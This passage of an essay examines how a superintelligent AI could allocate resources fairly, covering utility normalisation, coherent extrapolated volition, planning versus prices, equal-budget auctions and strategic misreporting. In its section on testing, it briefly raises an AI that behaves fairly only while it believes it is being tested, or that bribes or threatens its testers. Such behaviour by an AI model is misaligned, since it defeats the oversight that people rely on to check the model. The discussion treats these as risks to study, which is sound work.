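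Suppose an AI has 100 plans for the star. Tomas finds 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable, and cares about nothing else. Mira has one dream plan and one nightmare, and likes half of the other 98 slightly better than the rest. Normalised by range, Tomas's scores are 1 and 0, while Mira's are 1 for her dream plan, 0 for her nightmare, and 0.55 or 0.45 for the others. The AI has to choose between a plan that Tomas accepts and Mira scores at 0.45, and one that he rejects and she scores at 0.55.

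| Method | Tomas's gain from the first plan | Mira's loss from it | People like Mira needed to outweigh Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Equal variance | 2 | 1.16 | 2 |

Under equal range, Mira's dream and nightmare use up most of her scale and leave her little influence over everything else. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think equal range gives far too much power to anyone who sorts options into just two groups. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Equal range treats one lie as being as bad as moving from utilitarianism's best outcome to its worst, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer even to save her family.

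The case is less clear for people. If Mira's nightmare would really be as terrible for her as an unacceptable plan is for Tomas, the range scale describes them correctly, and her preferences among ordinary plans are mild. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow for this, and they separate how strongly people care from how much influence it would be fair to give them. For example, someone might accept that a utility monster has enormously strong preferences and still think it unfair to let those preferences settle everything.

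Their main argument for variance starts from the idea that a person who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the choice. Each person's scores are the coordinates of a point, with one dimension for each option. The points for indifferent people, whose coordinates are all equal, form a straight line. A person's "say" is her distance from that line. With ordinary straight-line distance, people have equal say exactly when their scores have equal variance.

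There are other ways to measure distance, and each gives a different standard of equal say. If distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, equal say requires equal ranges. If it is the sum of all the differences, equal say requires the same average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance, because straight-line distance treats all directions alike and because a separate argument from voting power can lead to the same method.

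In the three-person example, the two methods give similar results. Equal range gave (2, 3.7, 6.3), and equal variance gives about (2, 4.1, 5.9) if the AI treats every whole number of units from 0 to 12 as equally likely.

Both methods depend on which options the AI considers. If it removed Mira's dream and nightmare from the list of plans, her loss in the dispute would rise from 0.1 to 1 under equal range, and from 1.16 to 2 under equal variance. This would give her exactly as much influence as Tomas, even though neither of the removed plans was under discussion. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every method of this kind that leads to efficient outcomes has the same problem, unless it makes one person a dictator.

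Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore normalise once, over all the options a decision-maker might ever face, weighting each by how likely it seemed before any evidence came in. An AI's designers would have to supply those likelihoods, which would affect how much influence each person had.

### Letting humanity choose the rule

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to avoid fixing the rule in advance. His AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were "more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, then Fred wants box B in the sense that matters. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, which is why theproposal is called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

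Under CEV, a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might win over a weak and confused preference of 60%, so people have something closer to equal weight than equal votes. This requires a common scale for the strength of people's preferences, which Yudkowsky doesn't provide. He also wanted the AI to require more agreement before making something happen than before preventing it.

CEV could output a constitution, or the code of another AI that works quite differently, instead of a division of resources. People would therefore have equal standing in choosing the rule, but the rule they chose could be very unequal. Yudkowsky accepts this, and calls it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be deciding for everybody, and because he expected that he would get at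 least three out of ten rights wrong. As a safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off but not change anything.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for including everyone alive. He argued that programmers are ordinary people who haven't earned a larger vote than anyone else, and that leaving people out would give them a reason to fight over the AI. His most original reason relies on anonymity. Suppose a man called Dennis thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky invites anyone to advise him on what to do about Dennis, but says he will delete the adviser's name from the advice before reading it. Because advisers then can't ask for the world themselves, they have little reason to recommend giving it to Dennis.

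Yudkowsky applies the same test to enemies. He imagines terrorists who are writing a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a mistake. He would advise them to consult the whole of humanity, and they would advise him to do the same because they couldn't persuade him to consult only their side. His later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes including everyone as a Schelling point, an option people settle on because it stands out. Once Alice and Bob each see that others won't accept an AI that serves only one of them, including everyone is the obvious choice.

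These are good reasons for rival groups of humans to agree on a list, but weaker reasons for limiting it to living humans, because they depend on who can bargain, object or fight. Animals and people who haven't been born can't do any of these things, but neither can infants, whom the list includes. Moret objects that a superintelligence could also affect animals and possible digital minds in morally important ways, and proposes a "Sentientist" version of CEV that would take their volitions into account.

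Yudkowsky's original proposal leaves humanity to decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens. The later account adds that few people would gain much from hurting animals after a superintelligence arrived, so a small minority who strongly opposed such harm should be able to prevent it. That is a fair answer about cruelty but a less convincing one about resources, because people with unbounded wishes would gain from taking energy or land that animals need.

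Extending the list to animals makes equal weight harder to keep. Ants outnumber people by more than a million to one. If ants are sentient and each has the same weight as a person, their interests could easily outweigh all human interests. Someone who wants animals on the list may have to give up equal weight or find a scale on which an ant's utility varies much less than a person's.

Hibbard would let the people already on the list decide by consensus who joins it. This rule could cover digital copies as well as newborn children. It keeps the list open, but it gives the first members a power that later members never had.

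A procedure can also give everyone the same power and still let a few people exploit the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a parliament whose delegates bargain, on the understanding that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate decides everything. Everyone has an equal chance of being chosen. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the flaw. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in a hell that is 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If the bargaining fails, each of the others can expect

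0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore do better to hand over all the resources in exchange for being left alone. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from an equal chance of dictatorship.

### Is there a line of code to inspect?

Hibbard's multiplier, 1/|D|, could appear in a single line of a program, and anyone could check that it was the same for everybody. But the AI would learn the utilities by watching people, so they wouldn't be in that line. If its model of Tomas produced utilities half as large as it should, the effect on a sum would be the same as halving his weight, and nobody would see this by reading the code.

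Under Hibbard's design, equal weight is available only to people who accept close surveillance. He calls the design extremely intrusive and suggests letting people opt out. Someone who refuses to talk to the AI's assistants but lets it observe her still counts in the formula, though the AI's model of her may be less accurate. Someone who refuses to be modelled at all has no direct influence on the AI and depends on other people's compassion.

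A present-day language model doesn't even have the multiplier. Its program describes how a network of simple calculations fits together, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers call these numbers "weights", but no single one records how much Tomas counts. Companies also write documents describing how their models should behave and use them in training. Such a document can include an instruction in English to treat people equally, but the model may learn something different from it. The network might favour some people only in certain situations, through many small numbers that look harmless individually.

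This doesn't make the proposals incoherent, because none of them relies on writing human values by hand. Hibbard argues that people can't adequately describe their values with rules, so an AI has to learn them. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky thought ordinary programming would be worse than hopeless for the task. In the later account, CEV would be taught to an AI that has already learned to do what people mean.

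Designers can also state a requirement without knowing how a network stores it, and then test whether the AI meets it. Anonymity is the easiest to test. Suppose an AI gives A, B and C the allocation (2, 5, 5). It might be sharing equally and passing A's unused share to B and C, or it might be maximising a sum with hidden weights of 3, 6 and 1. Testers can find out by swapping B's and C's preferences and running the AI again. If it shares equally, the allocation stays at (2, 5, 5), but if it uses the hidden weights, B gets all twelve units.

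Equal weight is harder to test. If an AI consistently gives Tomas more than Mira, it may be counting him twice, or it may estimate that he gains twice as much from each unit. Testers can't call either a violation until the designers have specified a scale for comparing people's gains.

Hibbard proposed testing an AI's whole design before letting it act. The AI would run many times in a simulated world, and people would examine the results only after the simulations had finished, so that it couldn't bribe or threaten them. They could calculate statistics such as people's wealth and health. The simulations wouldn't have to predict the real future accurately, because they are meant to show what kind of world the AI would try to bring about.

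He argued that an AI in such a test would have no reason to behave well just to get out, because its goal would refer only to the simulated world. That works if the designers can write the goal down. If the AI has learned its goals, they can't be sure what those goals refer to, and it might treat people equally only while it believed that someone was testing it.

Running every possible test would also be difficult, because 8.2 billion people form about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs whose preferences testers could exchange. A random sample would soon reveal a bias against half of humanity. But if the AI secretly favoured one person, only about one pair in four billion would include that person, and a million random tests would almost certainly miss the bias. Testers would do better to start with the AI's owners and builders.

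## Would the AI need prices, or could it decide directly?

The three-person example has one resource and an AI that already knows everyone's utility function. An economy has millions of goods, and an AI running it would have to decide how to produce them as well as who gets them. Today, people settle most of this by buying and selling at prices. Economists have argued for a century about whether a planner could do it without prices.

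### The socialist calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a state that owned all the land, factories and materials could not decide rationally how to use them. People could still trade consumer goods, like the art lover in the essay who gives up cinema tickets to hear more good music. But nobody could buy or sell a blast furnace, so it would have no price.

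Suppose an AI can build a habitat from 10 tonnes of aluminium and 2 of copper, or from 4 of aluminium and 5 of copper. Neither design uses less of both metals. If a tonne of aluminium costs 3 and a tonne of copper costs 9, the first design costs 48 and the second 57. If copper costs 5 instead, the second is cheaper, at 37 against 40. Without prices, or something that does the same job, the AI can't tell which design leaves more for everybody else.

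The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find suitable prices by trial and error. A planning board announces a price for each input, and factory managers choose the cheapest way to produce at those prices. If copper runs short, the board raises its price, and if copper piles up, the board lowers it. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, points out that the debate already had the structure of an algorithm. Lange later took the same view, describing the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" (quoted in Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*).

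Lange accepted that planners need prices, but not that the prices have to come from trade between private owners. Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the real difficulty was that nobody could ever assemble the facts the planners would need. Many of these facts are local or short-lived, or people know them without being able to put them into words. A shipper knows which lorry is about to leave half empty, but the lorry would be gone by the time a report reached the capital. Acemoglu (2023) reads this as an argument for decentralisation in general, not only for markets.

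An AI planner would therefore have to do an enormous calculation, find out what people know and want, and have a goal for ranking plans. Superintelligence would help a great deal with the calculation and somewhat with the knowledge, but it wouldn't make people agree on the goal.

### How hard is the calculation?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, treated planning as a problem of optimisation. Planners choose a quantity of every good so as to get the highest score they can, within the limits set by resources and technology. Suppose they have n quantities to choose and m limits to respect, and they accept an error of ε. If all the relationships are straight lines, the best guarantee he knew of for the number of steps was proportional to

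(m + n)^(3/2) · n² · log(1/ε)

If m grows along with n, the number of steps grows like n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and a desktop computer in 2012 could handle that many variables in a few minutes. But planners have to count the same product in two cities as two goods, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With only a thousand locations, there are 12 billion variables. Shalizi calculated that even if the smaller problem took one second, the larger one would take about a thousand years.

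An AI with a star could do better. Taken literally, the formula gives about 10³⁷ steps for 12 billion variables and the same number of limits. If each step erased a thousand bits, a computer running at the physical limit on one person's equal share of the Sun's output could finish in about five seconds. But a larger economy would have more goods and more places to put them. With 100,000 times as many variables, the same kind of computer would need the Sun's entire output for about six years to work out one plan. An AI would probably find shortcuts, since the formula describes the worst case, but it couldn't count on computing power always growing faster than the problem.

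The problem is hard because of fixed costs as well as size. A flight needs a crew and fuel even if it carries one passenger, and nobody can run half a flight. Problems with such costs fall outside the class that the formula covers, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. Shalizi adds that markets also handle fixed costs badly, because these costs tend to produce monopolies.

An AI that solved the planning problem would get prices as a by-product. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who developed this kind of planning, found that every limited input has a **shadow price**, the amount the score would rise if the planners had one more unit of it. The AI could use shadow prices to choose between the two habitats without anyone paying for anything. It could also announce them and let people buy what they liked. As far as Shalizi knew, this would save no computing, because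 finding the right prices is as hard as finding the plan.

Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy* (2018) argues that firms and individuals will use AIs too, so the economy will become more complex as AI improves, and no planner will ever be far enough ahead of the other AIs to predict what they will all do. One reader replied that the planner needn't predict them because it can tell them what to make.

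Another reader answered with the example of factories that can use either copper or silver. The planner's model shows no difference between the two metals, but each factory's AI can see that copper would leave a little to spare. All of them ask for copper, so the planner rations it, and then all of them ask for silver. If the planner lets the factories report how much the difference is worth to them, it has more or less reinvented prices. This is a good argument if the AIs are about equally capable. A superintelligence far more capable than the others, or in control of them, could model the factories in more detail, so it would have less of a problem.

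### Would the AI know enough?

AI has already weakened part of Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observe in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that a shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive that a customer liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from its sales data. They expect AI to make much more local knowledge transferable, including skills that workers can't explain.

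Their model has a headquarters and N local managers. Joint direction by headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ, and a manager working alone gets a fraction α of the ordinary return. If her knowledge can't be transferred, the managers should own the equipment they use. If it can, and headquarters is able to process information from K of the N sites, central ownership is certainly better when

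λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If there are very many sites, α is 0.5 and headquarters can process only a tenth of the sites, joint direction must multiply returns by more than 15 to meet this condition. If headquarters can process them all, a factor of 1.5 is enough. A superintelligence would raise headquarters' capacity, K, enormously, so in this model central control is better wherever coordination brings large gains.

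Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that head offices also have know-how, which local businesses could get through AI. A restaurant owner with a good enough AI, he argues, could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. He also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about command economies.

Distance is a more lasting obstacle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that vehicles on Mars have to act on their own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. In an economy that spanned the Milky Way, sending a question and getting an answer could take 200,000 years. Even a superintelligent AI would have to leave most decisions to local systems, though these could be copies of itself following a common rule.

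Preferences are harder to collect than sales figures. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that predictions work less well for people with unusual tastes. Some preferences may not exist until a person has to choose. If Mira has never considered how much computing she would give up for a lake, the AI can't look up the answer. It might predict her choice very accurately, but only by observing her as closely as Hibbard's design would. If she has a budget and sees the prices, the AI only needs to learn what she buys.

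Simulations haven't settled whether planners or markets do better. Fernández Salguero reports a computer experiment in which a planner and two kinds of market ran imaginary economies with 150 sectors. The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the better of the two markets. Loss combined unmet needs, inequality, waste and other failures. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. The planner could use the table showing which industries supply which, while the firms couldn't. In a typical run, about 41% of sectors had no firm at all, and the program always set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero.

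### What would the plan aim for?

Even a planner with unlimited computing power and perfect information needs to know how many towels are worth giving up for one more nappy. Kantorovich avoided the question by assuming the planners had already fixed the ratio of nappies to towels and only wanted to make as much of both as possible. Shalizi objects that somebody still has to choose the ratio.

He doubts that voting would solve the problem. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but the planners would fill in the details, which also involves choosing between people's interests. A dictator wouldn't help much either, since no single person has real preferences about millions of goods. A superintelligence could fill in all the details and show everyone what each goal would lead to. That might change some people's minds, but people could agree about every consequence and still prefer different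 goals, such as the sum, the product or leximin.

In a market, nobody has to choose a goal for the whole economy, but people can bid only what they have, so the outcome depends on how much money each of them started with. Shalizi thinks this amounts to valuing the whims of the rich above the needs of the poor. He blames inequality rather than exchange, and concludes that there is a strong case for combining markets with roughly equal spending power.

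### Dworkin's island auction

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described what that combination might look like in *What is Equality? Part 2* (1981). Shipwrecked people wash up on an uninhabited island with plenty of resources and agree that nobody has a prior claim to any of them. They choose an auctioneer, who gives everyone the same number of clamshells to use as money. The auctioneer prices every item and adjusts the prices until there is exactly one buyer for each. The resulting division is envy-free, which Dworkin calls passing the envy test.

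Equal bundles would also pass the envy test, but they can still be unfair. Dworkin imagined someone who trades all the island's resources for plovers' eggs and old claret and gives everyone the same amount. No one envies anyone else, but a person who hates both has good reason to complain. In the auction, she has as many clamshells to bid as everyone else, so she has as much influence on which goods the island ends up with.

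The price a person pays also reflects what others give up when she takes something. If many people want the beach, a plot there costs a large part of anyone's clamshells. Dworkin thought this was fair even to people with expensive tastes, but he treated disability and illness differently. He proposed asking how much insurance people would buy if they all faced the same risk, and then taxing everyone to pay the compensation that the insurance would have provided. This partly answers the objection that equal budgets leave a sick person to pay for her own treatment, but an AI would have to estimate what insurance people would have bought.

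### Equal budgets with two goods

Economists call the general method competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Everyone gets the same budget, and prices are set so that people want to buy exactly what there is. Hal Varian analysed it in *Equity, Envy, and Efficiency* (1974).

Suppose an AI has ten units of land and ten of computing. Tomas has given up on simulations and wants to build a real park, so he values each unit of land at 3 and each unit of computing at 1. Mira values computing at 3 and land at 1. If the AI gives each of them five units of both, each has a utility of

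5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20

Now the AI gives each of them ten tokens instead and looks for prices. It first tries 1.25 tokens for land and 0.75 for computing. Tomas gets more for his tokens from land, so he buys eight units. Mira prefers computing and tries to buy 13.3 units, more than there are. The AI therefore lowers the price of land and raises the price of computing, as Lange's planning board would have done. When both cost one token, Tomas buys all the land and Mira buys all the computing. Each has a utility of 10 × 3 = 30.

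The result is envy-free because the budgets are equal. Tomas could have bought Mira's ten units of computing with his own tokens, but chose not to because he values them at 10 and his land at 30. The same reasoning works with any number of people and goods, and it doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's.

The result is also Pareto efficient. Suppose another division made Tomas better off and left Mira no worse off. Tomas's new bundle would have to cost more than ten tokens, or he would have bought it already. Mira's would have to cost at least ten, since otherwise she could have bought it and spent the rest on something else she wanted. Together the two bundles would cost more than twenty tokens, but all the land and computing cost exactly twenty, so no such division is possible.

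Prices help much less in the original dispute over a star. If Mira and Tomas both want only energy, each buys half of it, and trade can't improve on an equal split. The gain in the example comes entirely from the difference in their tastes. Equal budgets can also fail when a good is indivisible. If two people each want only the *Mona Lisa*, both will try to buy it at any price up to their full budget, and neither can afford it at a higher price. The AI would then need to hold a lottery or have them take turns.

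### What equal budgets leave out

An AI that maximised the product of utilities would have reached the same division of the land and computing, with a product of 30 × 30 = 900 instead of 20 × 20 = 400. To see why, we can set the price of each good at the fraction by which one unit raises its owner's utility. A unit of land provides 3 of Tomas's 30 units of utility, so its price is 0.1, and his ten units cost 1. Mira's computing also costs 1. These fractions add up to 1 for each person whenever doubling a person's goods doubles their utility. Maximising the product then gives everyone a bundle of the same total price, as equal budgets would.

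The two methods give different results in the three-person example because doubling the units doesn't double utility for A or B. With only one good, A buys her two units and B and C split the rest, which gives (2, 5, 5). Maximizing the product gives (2, 3.4, 6.6).

Prices alone wouldn't make the division equal. Suppose the AI gave Mira 18 of the twenty tokens and Tomas two. At prices of 1.5 for computing and 0.5 for land, Mira would buy all the computing and six units of land, leaving Tomas four. Her utility would be 36 and his 12. This division is also efficient. Under suitable conditions, trade can lead to any efficient division if someone first redistributes the budgets, a result called the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics.

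*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) argues that superintelligent participants would strain the theorem, because they could plan and negotiate over horizons that human institutions can't keep up with. The proofs above assume that everyone takes prices as given. If one trader in the example could work out how its purchases would move the prices, it might buy less than it wanted in order to lower them.

### Food banks that bid with tokens

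Feeding America, a charity that supplies food banks across the United States, uses a market of this kind. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design it, described it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). The charity was distributing about 300 million pounds (136,000 tonnes) of food a year among more than 200 food banks.

Until 2005, the charity offered each load to the next food bank in a queue. Its staff couldn't see what a food bank had received from local donors, so they might offer potatoes to one whose warehouse was already full of them. Since then, food banks have bid for truckloads with tokens called shares. Those with more people in need receive more shares, and the charity redistributes the shares that food banks spend. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody else wants.

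Prendergast found that bidding let food banks sort themselves by what they preferred. A food bank with plenty of vegetables could save its shares for cereal without explaining its stocks to anyone. An AI that could see the stock in every warehouse would need the bids less, but it would still have to work out how much cereal was worth to each food bank. Equal budgets also need not mean equal amounts for every bidder. The charity gives larger budgets to food banks that serve more people, because it is trying to treat people alike rather than food banks.

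Societies refuse to use markets for some other goods. Das mentions organs for transplant, services for homeless people and places in elite public schools, though Iran does have a market in kidneys. Institutions allocate these goods in other ways, such as waiting lists, lotteries and rules based on a person's condition. In wartime, for example, medics may first treat the patients who would gain the most, passing over those who would recover anyway and those they can't save. If people object to selling kidneys because the rich would outbid the poor, giving everyone equal tokens would solve that problem. If they think nobody should have to choose between a kidney and a holiday, tokens don't help, and an AI would have to allocate kidneys directly.

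### Markets among AI agents

With millions of goods, few people would want to place their own bids. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a market in which AI agents trade for their users. In one example, two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The agent whose user cares more about the booking pays the other agent in a virtual currency to give way. The other agent can later spend that currency on something its own user cares about more.

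To make the starting point fair, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same initial amount of this currency, an idea they take from Dworkin. The agents would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in the task queue. The outcome should pass the envy test when leftover currency is counted. New currency could arrive at regular intervals so that the division could change with people's priorities.

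Equal currency may not give people equal bargaining power. In preliminary studies, more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. An agent that bids more cleverly, or gets more out of the same computing power, could leave its user better off even though everyone started with the same amount of currency. A superintelligence could largely remove this advantage by giving everyone an equally good agent. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would still need another way to have their preferences counted.

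The currency would also have to stay at least partly separate from ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues call an agent economy permeable to the extent that it and the human economy can affect each other. If people could freely exchange dollars for the virtual currency, the rich could buy extra bidding power, and the first trades would end the equal start. A barrier would prevent that, but it would also stop a poor person from selling currency she would gladly give up for cash. Tomašev and colleagues think some exchange might be useful if regulators keep it from defeating the currency's purpose.

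Any scheme that gives each person the same amount must also determine who is a person. Otherwise, someone could open a thousand false accounts and collect a thousand starting budgets. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require proof that each account belongs to a different human being, such as an iris scan or confirmation from people the system has already verified.

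## How could a rule cope with exaggerated claims, costly tastes and copied minds?

An iris scan would stop Tomas from collecting a thousand starting budgets under false names. It wouldn't stop him from exaggerating how much he wants energy, taking up a hobby that needs more of it, or making a thousand real copies of himself. Each of these would increase his share under some rules but not others.

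### How people gain by exaggerating

In the three-person example, an AI that maximises the sum of utilities gives C all twelve units and B nothing. Suppose the AI asks B for her utility function, and she says it is 10 ln(1 + x) instead of ln(1 + x). Each of her first nine units now seems to add at least as much utility as a unit for C, so the AI gives nine units to B and three to C. B's real utility rises from 0 to 2.3, while the real total falls from 12 to 5.3. C can win everything back by claiming 10x, B can reply with 1,000 ln(1 + x), and they can keep raising their claims without limit. The AI couldn't detect these exaggerations from their choices, because multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change which options a person prefers.

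Leximin, which raises the worst-off first, rewards the opposite lie. If C pretends to be hard to please and claims a utility of x/10, she gets 8.8 units instead of 2.2.

The product rule is immune to both lies because it ignores the scale of each person's utility, but the shape still matters. If C claims a utility of x², she gets 7.7 units instead of 6.6. This lie is harder to keep up, because someone whose utility really was x² would prefer a coin toss between nothing and twelve units to a guaranteed eight, and C would have to make the same choice whenever the AI tested her.

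Hibbard's scale runs from 0 to 1, so people can't multiply their scores by ten, but they can exaggerate by moving them towards 0 or 1. Besides her dream plan and her nightmare, Mira had 98 plans for the star, each of which she scored at 0.55 or 0.45. If she reports 1 instead of 0.55 and 0 instead of 0.45, she gets ten times as much influence over those 98 plans, as much as Tomas has. But she can then no longer tell the AI that she prefers her dream plan to the others she likes.

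Equal budgets reduce what people can gain by lying, but a lie can still help when there are few buyers. When Mira and Tomas divided ten units of land and ten of computing, she valued computing three times as much as land, he valued land three times as much as computing, and each ended up with a utility of 30. If Mira pretends to value land twice as much as computing, the AI sets the price of land at 1.33 tokens and the price of computing at 0.67. Tomas likes land even more than she claims to, so he spends all his tokens on it. She buys all the computing for 6.7 tokens and has enough left for 2.5 units of land. Her real utility rises to 32.5 and his falls to 22.5. Among billions of buyers, one person's lie would hardly change prices, so Mira would gain almost nothing.

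An AI that gives everyone equal quantities asks no questions, so nobody can gain by answering them falsely.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule that scores people's rankings can reward them for misreporting what they want. Suppose three people rank four plans for a star, and each person's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last none. Two people put a proof search first and a simulation second. Tomas puts the simulation first and the proof search second. All three put a garden third and a nature reserve last. The proof search wins by 8 points to 7. If Tomas moves it to the bottom of his list, it drops to 6 points and the simulation wins.

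The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that problems of this kind are almost unavoidable. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed the conjecture for "all significant systems of voting in which chance plays no role". The result, which *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* calls an important one about voting rules, covers any rule that meets three conditions:

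1. It always selects exactly one winner, without using chance.
2. At least three options can win.
3. People may rank the options in any order.

Every such rule either makes one person a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or lets somebody gain in some situation by misreporting her preferences. The theorem doesn't imply that lying usually helps or that people can easily see when it does. But if everyone had a superintelligent adviser, people could much more easily find the lies that would benefit them.

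An AI could discourage exaggerated claims by drawing one person at random and letting her choose. She has no reason to lie, because her answer counts only if she is drawn, and everybody has the same chance. But the winner could take the whole star.

The AI can also avoid the theorem by limiting what people can have preferences about. If each person cares only about her own share of one resource, everybody ranks larger shares above smaller ones, so the third condition fails. An equal split can therefore give nobody a reason to lie without making anyone a dictator. Once people also care about what others do with their shares, the AI can avoid the theorem only by ignoring some of those preferences.

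Designers of today's AI face the same problem. Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that the standard method in effect uses the points system that Tomas exploited to combine people's preferences. They studied newer methods designed for people who disagree, and found that a single dishonest person could ruin the result. In their example, the dishonest person exaggerates her view on a feature of the answers that nobody, including her, cares about, and so gains influence over the features that matter.

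They also proved that if k people give feedback, any method that never rewards lying will, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a method must either follow one person's wishes or choose between two fixed options. That person may want what everyone else hates, and the two options may be worthless to everyone.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose limiting the effect of exaggerated claims with an algorithm that estimates how much each person values each feature, then uses the median estimate. If three people's values are 2, 5 and 9, the third person can claim 900 without moving the median from 5. Under certain assumptions, this leaves people little reason to lie, and the result approaches the best possible as more people give more feedback. One assumption is that the AI can adjust each feature without affecting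 the others. That may be reasonable for the tone and length of an answer, but it fails for a fixed stock of energy, where more for Mira means less for Tomas.

### Would it help to read people's minds?

Instead of asking people what they want, a superintelligence could watch what they do, as Hibbard's design would. But once people know that the AI is watching, they can also make claims through their behaviour. If Tomas learns that people who spend every evening running simulations receive more energy, he has a reason to do the same. Giving up his evenings might not be worth it for a small gain, but it could be for a larger share of a star.

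Brain activity is harder to fake than a stated preference. In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, Krajbich and colleagues (2009) tested whether brain scans could keep people honest when a group decides whether to buy something that everybody will share. People usually have a reason to understate its value to them, because those who admit to wanting it pay more. Ten volunteers lay in a scanner and saw how much money the good would bring them, either $0 to $2 or $8 to $10. Each then reported a low or a high value. A computer program guessed the value from the scan, and volunteers paid more tax if their report differed from the guess.

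The program was right only 56% of the time, little better than chance, yet the volunteers almost always told the truth. Telling the truth was the better choice for anyone who believed the program was more than 55% accurate, and the volunteers' average estimate was 64%. The groups obtained 93% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 23% under the best comparable rule that relied on reports alone.

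An AI may therefore need only a slightly informative measurement and the power to fine people. But the program was detecting a reaction to a sum of money on a screen and had only two possibilities to tell apart. Krajbich and colleagues warn that the method might fail if people could interfere with the measurement. Wishes about the wider world may also be harder to detect in the brain. In *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015) found that the values people stated for environmental proposals didn't correlate with their brain activity.

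Suppose a superintelligence overcame all of this and read every want perfectly. B could no longer falsely claim to want energy ten times as much as she does. But if she could alter her mind until the claim was true, an AI that maximised the sum would correctly give her nine units. People would then compete for resources by changing what they want instead of lying about it.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect advanced technology to give people fairly fine control over their own motivations. They worry that employers, religions and political movements would press their members to become ever more committed. A rule that rewarded strong wants would add to the pressure, since a movement could win resources by making its members want them more intensely. As one safeguard, they suggest letting an earlier saved version of a digital mind approve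 or veto later changes to that mind. An AI could also count everyone's wants as they stood on a fixed date, but it would then ignore changes of mind that people later made for good reasons.

### Who should pay for costly tastes?

A person may be telling the truth about an expensive taste they have acquired, but that doesn't settle whether others should pay for it. Philosophers have argued about this since Ronald Dworkin raised the question in *What is Equality?* (1981). He imagined a society that keeps everyone equally satisfied, where a man called Louis sets out to acquire refined and expensive tastes. Once he has them, his old income no longer satisfies him, so the society must take money from others to bring him back up to their level.

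Leximin treats people this way. If C's tastes really change until her utility is x/10, she gets the same 8.8 units that she could have got by lying. An AI that maximises total utility instead cuts her from twelve units to one, because she now gets less utility from each unit. With equal budgets or equal quantities, she receives as much as before, so she alone is worse off because of her new taste.

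Dworkin thought people with expensive tastes should not get extra resources to satisfy them. People build their lives around their ambitions, so they can't reasonably treat them as misfortunes. He made an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he treated more like disabilities. Suppose Mira is proud of her search for proofs and would refuse a pill that made her lose interest in it. On his view, she has no claim to more energy than a poet who needs very little. She might have one if she hated her obsession and couldn't get rid of it.

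The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that what matters is whether a person could have avoided the disadvantage. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, while Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul didn't choose to love photography, and he hates fishing. Cohen thought that the community should help Paul because he had a genuine complaint. He thought Louis had a much weaker complaint because he acquired his tastes on purpose. Cohen later added that a person can be glad to have a taste and still think it bad luck that it costs so much.

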